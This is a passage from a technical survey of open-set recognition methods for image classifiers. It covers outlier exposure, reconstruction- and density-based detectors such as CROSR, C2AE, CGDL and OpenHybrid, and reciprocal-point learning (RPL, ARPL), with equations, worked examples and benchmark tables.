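These gains are much larger than OSRCI's, but the tests differ. Hendrycks and colleagues tested out-of-distribution detection, so the images to reject came from other datasets and included textures and random noise. Such images are usually easier to reject than held-out classes from the same dataset.

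They also compared real outliers with generated ones. A 2018 method by Kimin Lee and colleagues uses a GAN to generate images near the classifier's decision boundary and trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on them. On CIFAR-10, this method raised the AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%. Training the same network further with real outliers raised it to 97.2%. Known images with added noise did not work as outliers because the classifier memorised the noise pattern.

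Hendrycks and colleagues found that networks with an extra reject class did worse than networks trained to give uniform outputs on outliers, even when both used the same kind of outliers. In 2026, Van den Bergh and colleagues did not find this difference. On CIFAR+10, with MSP as the score, the AUROC was 97.9% for the extra class and 98.0% for both Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere, compared with 93.7% for ordinary training. On their harder ImageNet tests, the extra class did better than the other two methods.

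### PROSER and OpenGAN

Generating images takes a lot of computation. Adversarial reciprocal-point learning, for example, has an optional generator of "confusing samples", which van den Bergh and colleagues left out of their study because it would have been too computationally demanding to train at large scale. Two methods from 2021 instead generate features, which are much smaller than images.

PROSER, which Zhou, Ye and Zhan introduced in *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* (2021), needs no GAN. It takes two images of different known classes, such as a cat and a dog, and mixes their features partway through the network. The rest of the network then processes the mixture as an example of class *K* + 1, which has its own output for "unknown". PROSER also trains this extra output on the known images, so that a photograph of a cat scores highest for "cat" and second highest for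 "unknown". The extra output therefore acts as a threshold that adapts to each image, because an input that scores slightly too low for "cat" should be classified as "unknown" rather than "dog".

Kong and Ramanan (2021) combined real and generated stand-ins in *OpenGAN* because, they argued, a classifier trained to separate known images from a set of real outliers tends to overfit to those outliers, which cannot cover everything that may appear later. OpenGAN trains a discriminator on features of known images and real outliers, along with fake features from a generator. At test time, the discriminator's output is the score for being known. Because GAN training is unstable, they use a validation set of outliers to choose among discriminators from different stages of training. They found that, with this selection, even an ordinary GAN discriminator trained only to tell known data from generated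 fakes could match the best earlier methods. As with OpenMax, this choice requires examples of unknown images.

### How closely the stand-ins must match

Every method in this group depends on a network generalising from the substitutes to classes it has never seen. *Counterfactual Zero-Shot and Open-Set Visual Recognition* (2021) argues that the unknown classes cannot be generated because there could be infinitely many of them, so it generates examples of the known classes instead. Dhamija and colleagues argue that, with real images, an extra class works only if a network that labels the known unknowns correctly also labels other unknowns correctly. This holds in many academic datasets but not necessarily elsewhere.

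Ge and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that unknown classes share properties with the known ones, so that a system for reading characters will be given other characters and not colour photographs. This assumption is reasonable for some applications, but when it fails there is no particular reason to expect G-OpenMax to work.

Neal and colleagues argue that the stand-ins need not look like the unknown classes if they lie just outside the known ones. They compare this to an SVM, which needs only the training points nearest the boundary. A boundary that separates cats from almost-cats should also separate cats from horses. But the boundary need not enclose the cats, which weakens the argument. Since the extra logit in OSRCI is fixed at 0, the network classifies an input as unknown only when every known logit is negative. It therefore still accepts a half-space of feature space for each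 known class, so open space risk remains.

Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise the diversity of the outliers. Their network for house numbers became better at rejecting emojis even though its training outliers were photographs of natural scenes and other objects. For a CIFAR-10 network, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 78.5% with ten CIFAR-100 classes among the outliers to 85.1% with 30, and then barely changed as more were added. Using only 50,000 of the tiny images worked almost as well as using many more.

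Even a diverse set of stand-ins needs some examples that are close to the known classes. Dhamija and colleagues found that a digit classifier trained with letters as known unknowns also rejected CIFAR photographs, but one trained with CIFAR photographs did not reliably reject letters. A network can separate digits from photographs using cues such as colour or background, which don't distinguish digits from letters. Hendrycks and colleagues found something similar with text, where detection improved significantly after they processed the outliers to look more like the known data.

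The tests may hide part of the problem. For CIFAR+10, van den Bergh and colleagues took the known unknowns from CIFAR-100, which also supplies the unknown classes. Training could therefore teach the network to tell CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images, which would exploit the weakness of this test described earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues removed all CIFAR images from their tiny images, but other pictures of the same kinds of objects could have remained, so some "unknown" classes may have been present in training.

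Stand-ins can also be too similar to the known classes. Van den Bergh and colleagues trained networks on digits, with the letters *a* to *m* as known unknowns. Handwritten *i* and *l* often look like a 1, so a loss that shrinks the features of those letters also shrinks those of many 1s, which they call magnitude collapse. With ordinary training, the system accepted and correctly labelled between 94% and 98% of 1s, depending on the postprocessor. The range was 58% to 89% with Objectosphere and 66% to 87% with Outlier Exposure.

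The extra class does not push features toward zero, because the network needs fairly large features to give any output a high probability. Its results on 1s still ranged from 67% to 95%, so avoiding the collapse did not fully solve the problem. The damage was limited to 1s. The letter *g* can look like a 9, yet all three methods recognised more 9s than ordinary training did.

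## Detecting unknowns by reconstruction or density

Methods based on reconstruction or density try to learn more from images of known classes instead of using outside examples to stand in for unknown ones. Yoshihashi and colleagues noted that the network in OpenMax can discard details that would expose an unknown class. Training the network to reconstruct its input as well makes it keep more of these details. Density methods estimate how likely an input is under the distribution of the training images and reject unlikely inputs.

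Reconstruction methods usually use an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the code, and its decoder turns the code back into an image. Training reduces the reconstruction error, the difference between the original image and the reconstruction. The code is too short to store every pixel, so the autoencoder has to rely on patterns in its training images, such as the strokes that digits share. An image without those patterns should come back distorted. But the training loss covers only known classes, so it does not penalize an autoencoder that also reconstructs unknown classes well.

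### CROSR: adding a code to the logits

CROSR, the method of Yoshihashi and colleagues, trains one network to classify and reconstruct inputs by minimizing the sum of the two losses. An ordinary autoencoder narrows from layer to layer, which would hurt a classifier that needs wide layers. CROSR therefore keeps the classifier at full width and adds side branches at several stages. Each branch compresses its stage's output, to 32 numbers in the image experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The compressed outputs form the code *z*. The decoder reconstructs the image starting from the last stage, adding the information from each branch along the way.

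At test time, CROSR no longer needs the decoder. It runs OpenMax with a different distance:

$$d(x,C_i)=\lVert [y,z]-\mu_i\rVert_2$$

Here *y* is the vector of logits, *z* is the code, [*y*, *z*] is the two joined together, and *μ_i* is the mean of the joined vectors in class *i*. CROSR fits the Weibull distributions to distances from these means, then moves activation from the known logits to the unknown class as OpenMax does. If a horse's logits are 3 away from the cat mean and its code is 4 away, the joined distance is 5. An image with the logits of a typical cat can therefore still be an outlier if its code is far from the cat mean. Reconstruction only shapes the code during training, and CROSR does not measure how well it can reconstruct a test image.

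Yoshihashi and colleagues trained networks on all of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and tested them with images from other datasets as unknowns. The table shows F-measures for MNIST with Omniglot characters, which come from many alphabets, as unknowns, and for CIFAR-10 with cropped ImageNet photographs as unknowns.

| Training | Detector | MNIST, plain network | CIFAR-10, plain network | CIFAR-10, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
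| Classification only | OpenMax | 0.680 | 0.660 | 0.696 |
| Classification and reconstruction | OpenMax | 0.780 | 0.655 | 0.729 |
| Classification and reconstruction | CROSR | 0.793 | 0.721 | 0.733 |

On MNIST and with DenseNet, most of the gain came from training with reconstruction, even when the detector used only the logits. On CIFAR-10 with the plain network, that training did not improve OpenMax, and the whole gain came from using the code. The side branches also have to compress. A version without compression scored 0.621 on the plain CIFAR-10 network, worse than ordinary OpenMax.

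CROSR did worse than ordinary OpenMax on images of random noise, with an F-measure of 0.826 against 0.890. When Yoshihashi and colleagues replaced the distance from the mean with a one-class SVM, which learns a boundary around the known data, CROSR's F-measure rose to 0.979 on noise but fell to 0.702 on Omniglot. Its representation evidently contains information that a distance from one mean per class misses.

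CROSR adds little processing time at test. On the plain network, it took 16.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 11.7 for OpenMax and 9.3 for softmax. With DenseNet, CROSR took 72.4 milliseconds and OpenMax took 69.4. Closed-set accuracy hardly changed.

### C2AE: trying every class label

Oza and Patel (2019), in *C2AE*, use the reconstruction error itself as the score. They first train an encoder and a classifier on the known classes in the ordinary way. Then they freeze both and train a decoder, which receives the encoder's features *z* and a class label that may be wrong. Two small networks turn the label *j* into vectors *γ_j* and *β_j*, which rescale and shift the features:

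$$z_j=\gamma_j\odot z+\beta_j$$

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Given a photograph of a cat and the label "cat", the decoder should reproduce the photograph. Given the same photograph and the label "dog", it should produce some other training image that does not show a cat. The losses for the right label (the match) and the wrong label (the non-match) are

$$L^{m}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert X_i-\tilde X_i^{m}\rVert_1,\qquad L^{nm}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert X_i^{nm}-\tilde X_i^{nm}\rVert_1$$

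*X_i* is the original image, *X_i^{nm}* is a randomly chosen image of another class, and the tildes mark the decoder's outputs. Training minimizes *αL^m* + (1 − *α*)*L^{nm}*, with *α* = 0.9. The decoder cannot predict a random target, so its lowest-loss output for a wrong label is probably a blurred, typical image, which is a poor copy of the cat.

C2AE leaves the classifier's features unchanged, but its reconstruction error can still reflect details those features discard, because it measures the difference between the decoder's output and the original image. If a horse had exactly the same features as a dog, the decoder would produce a dog, and the difference from the horse would count as error.

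To set a threshold, Oza and Patel collect the errors of the training images under right and wrong labels. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution, the extreme-value model for how far values exceed a high cut-off, to the largest match errors and the smallest non-match errors. The threshold *τ* then minimizes the estimated probability of a mistake:

$$\tau^*=\arg\min_\tau\;\left[(1-p_u)\,P(r^{m}>\tau)+p_u\,P(r^{nm}<\tau)\right]$$

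where *r^m* and *r^{nm}* are the two kinds of error and *p_u* is the assumed share of unknown inputs. (The printed formula has the second inequality reversed.)

For a new image, C2AE runs the decoder once for each of the *K* known labels and measures the reconstruction error each time. If the smallest error is below the threshold *τ*, it accepts the image and returns the classifier's label. Otherwise it returns "unknown". For example, if the errors for cat, dog and rabbit are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 and *τ* is 0.5, C2AE accepts the image because 0.3 is below 0.5.

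The label that gives the smallest reconstruction error may differ from the one the classifier predicts. In the example, the classifier might predict "cat", and C2AE would return "cat" even though the decoder reconstructs the image well only when given the label "dog". *Deep Learning Based Open Set Acoustic Scene Classification* (2020) adapts the method to sound recordings and classifies a recording as unknown when the two labels differ. It also trains the decoder to output silence for a wrong label, which is a simpler target than a recording from another class.

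Trying every label also gives an unknown image *K* chances to produce an error below the threshold *τ*, while each non-match error used to set *τ* comes from a single wrong label. If each label had an independent 1% chance of producing such a low error, the chance that at least one did would be 18% with 20 classes and almost 100% with 1,000. Real errors are not independent, so the effect should be weaker, but it grows with the number of classes. Test time also grows, as Oza and Patel acknowledge, because each image needs one decoder pass per known class.

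On the splits of Neal and colleagues, with a similar network, C2AE had an AUROC of 89.5% on CIFAR-10 and 74.8% on TinyImageNet, compared with 69.9% and 58.6% for OSRCI. On digits it led by about a point or less. Oza and Patel copied the other methods' scores from the earlier paper, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from how they trained their network.

Their test on face photographs reveals more about the mechanism. A decoder trained only with correct labels beat a softmax threshold, but its F-measure fell quickly as they added unknown people. Adding the non-match loss kept the F-measure fairly stable. The extreme-value threshold helped further, and adjusting *p_u* to the openness of the test added only a little. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional Gaussian Distribution Learning for Open Set Recognition*, object that C2AE's results depend heavily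 on which images serve as the wrong targets.

### CGDL: one Gaussian per class

Sun and colleagues build on the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the code. The decoder receives a random draw from these distributions, and a penalty pulls them toward a standard normal distribution. Training images therefore occupy a known region of the code space, and an image whose code falls outside it may belong to an unknown class. However, all the known classes share this region, so the code is of little use for telling them apart.

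Conditional Gaussian distribution learning (CGDL) gives each class *k* its own Gaussian with a learned mean *μ^{(k)}*. For an image of that class, the penalty is

$$D=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j}\left[\sigma_j^2+(\mu_j-\mu_j^{(k)})^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2\right]$$

where *μ_j* and *σ_j* are the encoder's outputs for the *j*-th number in the code. The penalty is zero when the mean matches the class mean and every standard deviation is 1. The full loss adds the reconstruction error and the cross-entropy of a softmax classifier that works on the code. Extra connections between encoder and decoder layers help preserve details, much like CROSR's side branches.

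After training, Sun and colleagues fit a Gaussian *f_k* to the codes of the correctly classified images in each class. For a new code *z*, they take the box centred on the class mean *m_k* that has *z* at one corner, and compute

$$P_k(z)=1-\int_{\text{box}} f_k(t)\,dt$$

CGDL rejects an image if *P_k* is below 0.5 for every class, or if its reconstruction error exceeds a limit that 95% of training images meet.

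The printed box rule is lenient. The Gaussian has no correlations between coordinates, so the integral is a product of one probability per coordinate. If a single coordinate is within about two thirds of a standard deviation of the class mean, its probability is below 0.5, which keeps the whole product below 0.5 and *P_k* above 0.5, no matter how far the other 31 coordinates are from the mean. The Gaussian test therefore does not bound the accepted region, and only the limit on reconstruction error can reject such an image. *Open Set Recognition with Conditional Probabilistic Generative Models* (2020) uses the same formula.

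Sun and colleagues tested the parts of the method on CIFAR-100 with 15 known classes. Reconstruction error alone performed worst of all the variants, below even a softmax threshold of 0.5. The Gaussian test visibly helped only when the model had the extra connections between layers, and adding reconstruction error to it helped slightly more. Like the face experiment with C2AE, these results suggest that reconstruction error alone is a poor way to detect unknowns.

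On the standard splits, CGDL had the highest F-measure of the methods compared on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR+50, but its lead on MNIST (0.016) was smaller than its standard deviation across splits (0.055). On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.655, below CROSR's 0.668. CGDL did better when all CIFAR-10 classes were known and the unknowns were photographs from outside the dataset, scoring between 0.806 and 0.840. C2AE was at most 0.023 behind, while CROSR scored between 0.720 and 0.749.

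CGDL's claimed advantage over OpenMax on random noise depends on the baseline. Sun and colleagues report 0.859 for CGDL and 0.826 for OpenMax, but the OpenMax figure matches its score on the network that Yoshihashi and colleagues trained with reconstruction. On their ordinary network, OpenMax scored 0.890.

A single Gaussian may be too simple for a varied class, just as a single mean may be in OpenMax. *Open-Set Recognition with Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (2020) allows several clusters within each class.

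### When unfamiliar images look more likely

A normalising flow estimates the density of an image directly. It is a reversible network *f* that maps images to points *z* with a simple distribution, usually a standard normal. The density of an image *x* is then given by

$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The second term accounts for how much *f* stretches or compresses space around *x*. In one dimension, if *f* halves its input, *x* = 2 maps to *z* = 1. The standard normal density at *z* = 1 is 0.242, and halving it for the compression gives a density of 0.121 at *x* = 2.

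Density models can fail badly at open-set recognition by assigning higher likelihood to unknown images than to known ones. They seem well suited to the task because total probability must be 1, so training on known images should leave little density for the rest. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports likelihoods from Glow, a flow trained on CIFAR-10, in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46, while house numbers from SVHN averaged only 2.39. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the average gap is about 3,300 bits per image. A system that rejected the least likely images would therefore tend to reject known images, such as dogs and lorries, before the unknown house numbers.

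A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than new pictures of clothing. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same reversal with a VAE and with PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, so it is not limited to flows. Averaging five Glow models did not help. However, the effect was one-sided, since a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

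Part of the explanation is that the most likely point need not resemble a typical sample. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, nearly all samples lie about 55 units from the centre, yet the density is highest at the centre. Nalisnick and colleagues found that house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less, so they "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution. For a simplified flow that stretches space equally for every image, they approximated the difference in average log-likelihood between SVHN and CIFAR-10 as

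$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2+6.5\,\alpha_2^2+14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in the colour channels, each *α* depends on the network's weights, and *σ²* is the variance of the simple distribution. No choice of weights can make the expression negative. The approximation is crude, as they admit, but it correctly predicted that making images greyer would raise their likelihood. Images of a single colour were the most likely of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

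*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) examines what the layers of a flow learn. Many of these layers predict some pixels from others, and the likelihood is high when the predictions are good. A pixel surrounded by black pixels is probably black, whether the image shows a shirt or the digit 7. A flow trained only on images of clothing can therefore predict pixels just as well in images of digits. Flows have the capacity to separate two datasets, as Kirichenko and colleagues showed by training them explicitly to do so, but ordinary training does little to make them learn what an image shows. Researchers were still looking for remedies in 2026, for example in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026).

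### Density of learned features

If a flow on pixels pays too much attention to local detail, one could give it features that already reflect the content of the image. Kirichenko and colleagues report that flows trained on such features detect unfamiliar data better. OpenHybrid, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition*, introduced, trains the features and the flow together. An encoder turns an image into 512 features, which go both to a classifier and to a flow. The loss is

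$$L=L_C+\lambda L_D$$

where *L_C* is cross-entropy, *L_D* is the average negative log-density of the features, and *λ* is 1. Minimizing *L_D* alone would favour an encoder that maps every image to nearly the same point, since tightly packed features have a high density. *L_C* works against this because the classifier needs the classes to stay apart.

OpenHybrid rejects an image if its log-density is below a threshold, and otherwise returns the classifier's label. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold to the lowest log-density of any training image plus a constant (80 in their experiments). A single training image with an unusually low log-density can therefore lower the threshold, though this doesn't affect AUROC.

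OpenHybrid had an AUROC of 95.0% on the CIFAR-10 split and 79.3% on TinyImageNet. A hybrid model that applied its flow directly to pixels reached only 58.3% and 52.0%. OpenHybrid reached 99.8% when all of CIFAR-10 was known and images of house numbers were unknown, the pair of datasets on which flows had failed.

Zhang and colleagues' F-measures help separate the effect of fitting the flow to features instead of pixels from the effect of joint training. On the CIFAR-10 split, the model with a flow on pixels scored 0.673. Training the encoder and classifier first, then fitting a flow to the frozen features, gave 0.791, and joint training gave 0.865. Some of the first increase may come from a better classifier, because F-measure also depends on labelling known images correctly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the encoder arranges the images in a way that suits the flow's single Gaussian,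 but say they cannot prove it.

Joint training means fitting a second network, the flow, alongside the classifier, and the flow must also run on every test image. It has only 512 inputs, which limits the computation, and it can be smaller than the one Zhang and colleagues used. Cutting the flow from ten blocks to four lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 by only half a point.

Later work kept the density model but often took its features from an existing classifier. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) fits a diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove noise, to the features of a ResNet-18. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) also uses ResNet-18 features and proves that likelihood is the best possible score if unknown inputs are spread uniformly. This assumption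 resembles the principle of indifference behind open space risk, and it also depends on the chosen space. Inputs spread uniformly over pixel space will generally not be spread uniformly over feature space, so the theorem cannot determine which space to use.

A density model fitted to an ordinary classifier's features can also miss unknowns that the classifier confuses with known classes. If dogs are a known class and horses are not, and the network maps a horse onto the features of a dog, even a perfect density model will assign the horse a high likelihood. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) combines density scores from several pretrained encoders, which could help when one encoder confuses the two animals and another does not.

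## Reciprocal-point learning

Reciprocal-point learning changes how the network arranges its features, unlike a density model fitted to an existing classifier's features. Its basic version trains only on images of the known classes. It developed from prototype learning, which represents each class by a learned point in feature space.

### Prototypes as class centres

OpenMax computes its class means after training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning*, trained the centre of each class together with the network. They call these centres prototypes, and a new image gets the label of the nearest one. With one prototype *m_k* per class, the probability of class *k* is

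$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{-\gamma\lVert f(x)-m_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{-\gamma\lVert f(x)-m_j\rVert^2}}$$

where *f(x)* is the feature vector and *γ* controls how sharply the probabilities respond to distance. Their full method, generalized convolutional prototype learning (GCPL), minimizes

$$-\log p(y\mid x)+\lambda\,\lVert f(x)-m_y\rVert^2$$

where *y* is the correct class. The first term separates the classes, and the second, the prototype loss, pulls each image toward the prototype of its own class.

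Yang and colleagues added the prototype loss because the first term alone divides the whole feature space among the classes, as softmax does. An image far from every prototype can therefore get a probability near 1 for the nearest one, as with the nearest-class-mean classifier. Its distance to that prototype would still be large, so distance is a safer score than probability for detecting unknowns.

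Their rejection test supports this. They trained networks on MNIST digits and used CIFAR-10 photographs as unknowns. At a threshold that accepted 99.2% of the digits, GCPL rejected 99.99% of the photographs when scoring by distance and 96.3% when scoring by probability. An ordinary softmax network that accepted 99.1% of the digits rejected only 25.2% of the photographs. However, digits and photographs are easy to tell apart. The networks also had only two features, so that Yang and colleagues could plot them, and this limit may have hurt softmax more than GCPL.

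Yang and colleagues also tried up to five prototypes per class on CIFAR-10, but closed-set accuracy was highest with one, at 90.7%. They suggest that a deep network can map even a varied class to a single cluster. If so, OpenMax's single mean per class would be less of a problem, at least for networks trained this way.

Chen and colleagues object that GCPL models only the known classes. Its loss does not determine where the network maps unknown images, so a prototype may end up in the region where most of them fall. In their plots of networks trained on digits, unknown images spread over the whole feature space and overlapped with the known classes. They also report that GCPL did worse than softmax in these tests, unlike in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. The difference may come from the choice of score, since GCPL achieved its best result in the earlier experiment only with distance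 as the score.

### RPL: a point for "not a cat"

In 2020, Chen and colleagues proposed reciprocal point learning (RPL), which replaces the prototype of each class with a point representing everything outside that class. The reciprocal point for "cat" represents other training classes, such as dogs and rabbits, and ideally also classes absent from training, such as horses. The farther an image's features are from this point, the more likely the image is to be a cat.

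A class *k* can have several reciprocal points *p_1^k* to *p_M^k*, and RPL averages the squared distances to them:

$$d(f(x),P^k)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert f(x)-p_i^k\rVert^2,\qquad p(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{\gamma d(f(x),P^k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\gamma d(f(x),P^j)}}$$

The classification loss is again −log *p*(*y*|*x*). The exponent now has a positive sign, so training moves the embeddings of cat images away from the reciprocal point for "cat".

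The inversion has surprisingly little effect on how the network assigns labels. With one reciprocal point per class, the squared distance expands to

$$\lVert f-P^k\rVert^2=\lVert f\rVert^2-2f\cdot P^k+\lVert P^k\rVert^2$$

The term ‖*f*‖² is the same for every class, so it cancels in softmax, leaving an ordinary linear classifier with weights proportional to −*P^k*. A prototype at the opposite position, −*P^k*, would give the same weights and differ only in the constant. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that with the classification loss alone, the features are still linearly separable, much as with softmax. Their plots for this case also show a large overlap between known and unknown images.

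RPL therefore adds a margin loss. For an image of class *k*, it is

$$L_o=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\lVert f(x)-p_i^k\rVert^2-R^k\right)^2$$

where *R^k* is a learned margin. The total loss is the classification loss plus *λL_o*. If the margin for "cat" is 6, a cat at a squared distance of 8 from its reciprocal point has a penalty of 4, and a cat at a squared distance of 5 has a penalty of 1. The margin loss therefore holds cats at a roughly constant distance from their reciprocal point and penalizes them for being too close as well as too far.

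At test time, the score for being known is the largest distance to any class's reciprocal points:

$$s(x)=\max_k\, d(f(x),P^k)$$

RPL rejects an image if this score is low, which means that the image is fairly close to the reciprocal points of all classes.

More reciprocal points per class add little to this score. The average squared distance to several points equals the squared distance to their mean plus a constant, which is the points' average squared distance from that mean. For classification and scoring, eight points therefore work like one point with an adjustable constant, and they cannot represent eight separate kinds of non-cat. The points do have separate effects in the margin loss. Chen and colleagues found that eight points improved detection slightly, while too many increased the computation needed for training and reduced performance. Hur, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Learning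 Classifiers of Prototypes and Reciprocal Points for Universal Domain Adaptation*, say that multiple reciprocal points make their method robust. The method adapts a classifier to a new kind of image that may include unknown classes.

### Known classes at the edge, unknown classes in the middle

The classification loss pushes images of cats away from the reciprocal point for "cat". It also pulls this point toward images of other classes that the network gives some probability of being cats. With many known classes, those images lie in many directions, so the point tends to settle near the middle. The margin loss limits how far the cat images can move from this point. If the same happens for every class, the known classes form a ring, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, around a central region that contains the reciprocal points.

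Chen and colleagues expect unknown images to fall into this central region because a network trained to detect features of cats and dogs should respond weakly to an image with few of those features. The image's feature vector should then lie near the origin. Dhamija and colleagues had observed this with digits and Devanagari characters.

The resulting geometry is the reverse of GCPL's. With distance as the score, GCPL accepts images inside a ball around each prototype and rejects the rest. RPL rejects images that lie inside the balls around all the reciprocal points and accepts everything outside this overlap. Because the overlap is bounded, RPL's acceptance region is unbounded, which gives RPL a worse open space risk in feature space than GCPL by the definition of Scheirer and colleagues.

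The margin loss constrains only the features of training images, so an unfamiliar image with a very long feature vector can lie far beyond the ring. RPL will then accept it with a higher score than a typical cat. Chen and colleagues describe RPL as reducing open space risk, but this case is at odds with their claim that the bounded space prevents arbitrarily high confidence on unknown images.

### Air-300 and the weight of the margin loss

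Chen and colleagues tested the margin loss on Air-300, their collection of aircraft photographs, with 180 known and 120 unknown classes. They also used ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with 1,000 known classes and 5 to 1,280 training images per class. The unknown images for that test came from additional classes in ImageNet 2010. The table gives closed-set accuracy and AUROC in percent. RPL++ adds GCPL's prototype loss to RPL.

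| Method | Air-300 accuracy | Air-300 AUROC | ImageNet-LT accuracy | ImageNet-LT AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 85.7 | 77.1 | 37.8 | 53.3 |
| GCPL | 84.5 | 79.1 | 37.1 | 54.5 |
| RPL, *λ* = 0 | 84.6 | 64.6 | 38.7 | 55.0 |
| RPL, *λ* = 0.01 | 87.9 | 82.5 | 39.0 | 55.0 |
| RPL, *λ* = 0.1 | 88.8 | 83.1 | 39.0 | 55.1 |
| RPL, *λ* = 1 | 86.7 | 81.7 | 38.2 | 54.4 |
| RPL++ | 89.0 | 84.1 | 39.7 | 55.2 |

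On Air-300, RPL's AUROC was 12.5 points below that of softmax without the margin loss and 6 points above it with the loss weighted at *λ* = 0.1. A weight of 0.01 gave most of the gain. In plots of networks trained on digits, the reciprocal points collapsed to the origin without the margin loss. If the same happened on Air-300, the score was little more than the length of the feature vector, which would mean that length alone was a poor sign of an unknown aircraft.

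On ImageNet-LT, the AUROC rose from 53.3% to 55.1%, still close to chance. RPL without the margin loss reached 55.0%, so this test gives almost no evidence that bounding the space helps. Chen and colleagues point out that detecting unknowns is difficult when the network labels so few known images correctly.

RPL also labelled the known aircraft more accurately than softmax, especially in rare classes. Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 74.0% in the smallest 20% of classes and from 86.5% to 89.5% in the rest. Some of the improvement in AUROC may therefore come from a better classifier. RPL++'s success suggests that prototypes and reciprocal points are compatible, since the prototype loss can tighten each class after the reciprocal points have pushed it outward.

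In *Supplementary Material for Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points*, Chen reports F-measures on CIFAR-100 with 15 known classes and increasing openness. RPL scored 60.4 compared with 59.0 for softmax at 18% openness, and 21.2 compared with 20.2 at 49%. All methods used a probability threshold of 0.1. With 15 classes, the largest probability is always at least 0.067, so this threshold rejects only images with nearly equal probabilities for all classes. The scores therefore probably reflect closed-set accuracy more than the ability to reject unknowns.

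### ARPL: a new distance and a one-sided margin

Adversarial reciprocal point learning (ARPL), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, changes both the distance and the margin loss. For a feature vector with *m* entries and one reciprocal point per class, the distance is

$$d_e=\frac{1}{m}\lVert f-P^k\rVert^2,\qquad d_d=f\cdot P^k,\qquad d=d_e-d_d$$

The dot product *d_d* is negative when the feature vector and the reciprocal point lie in opposite directions, which increases *d*. ARPL therefore encourages cats to lie opposite their reciprocal point as well as far from it. The dot product also makes the position of the origin matter. The RPL loss stays the same if all features and reciprocal points shift together, so it does not require the middle of the ring to be near the origin, where short feature vectors lie.

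ARPL divides only the squared distance by *m*, the number of features, so the dot product dominates the classification when *m* is large. With 512 features, the squared distance contributes a coefficient of −2/512, or about −0.004, to *f*·*P^k*, while the dot product term contributes −1. ARPL therefore assigns labels almost exactly as a linear layer with weights −*P^k* would, apart from a constant for each class.

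The new margin loss is

$$L_o=\max(d_e-R,\,0)$$

The margin loss penalizes only images that are farther than *R* from their reciprocal point. With *R* = 6, a cat at *d_e* = 8 has a penalty of 2, and a cat at *d_e* = 5 has none. Chen and colleagues argue that RPL's squared loss restricts the known classes too strongly and makes them harder to tell apart. They use *d_e* alone in the margin to cover a larger range of images from other classes.

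Suppose ARPL uses two features, with *R* = 6, *γ* = 1, and reciprocal points at (−1, 0) for "cat" and (1, 0) for "dog". An image of a cat has the features (3, 0). Its *d_e* from the "cat" point is 16/2 = 8 and its dot product is −3, so *d* = 11. For the "dog" point, *d_e* is 4/2 = 2 and the dot product is 3, so *d* = −1. The network is almost certain that this is a cat, but the image still gets a margin penalty of 2 because its *d_e* from the "cat" point exceeds *R* by that amount.

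Moving this cat farther out would barely reduce the classification loss, so the margin loss pulls it inward. If the reciprocal points and *R* stay fixed, it moves to about (2.46, 0), where *d_e* is 6. A cat that starts at (1, 0) has no margin penalty, so the classification loss pushes it outward. Both cats move toward the same edge, and dogs move toward the corresponding edge on the other side.

The table adds two unknown images. "Score" is the larger of the two distances.

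| Image | Features | Distance for "cat" | Distance for "dog" | Probability of "cat" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat before the step inward | (3, 0) | 11 | −1 | 0.99999 | 11 |
| Cat at the edge | (2.46, 0) | 8.46 | −1.39 | 0.99995 | 8.46 |
| Unknown near the middle | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.925 | 0.125 | 0.69 | 0.925 |
| Unknown far to the side | (0, 5) | 13 | 13 | 0.50 | 13 |

The unknown image near the middle has a probability of 0.69 for "cat", so a threshold of 0.5 would accept it. Its score of 0.925 is far below the scores of the cats, so it is easy to detect by distance. The two distances serve as the network's logits, and softmax loses this information because it depends only on the difference between them. ARPL's score is the largest of these logits, so it is a form of the maximum logit score.

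The image at (0, 5) shows the opposite problem. It is equally far from both reciprocal points, so the network assigns equal probability to cat and dog. Yet it has the highest score in the table, so any threshold on that score that accepts the cats would accept it too, whereas a threshold on probability would reject it. The choice between the two scores therefore depends on whether unknown images stay near the middle.

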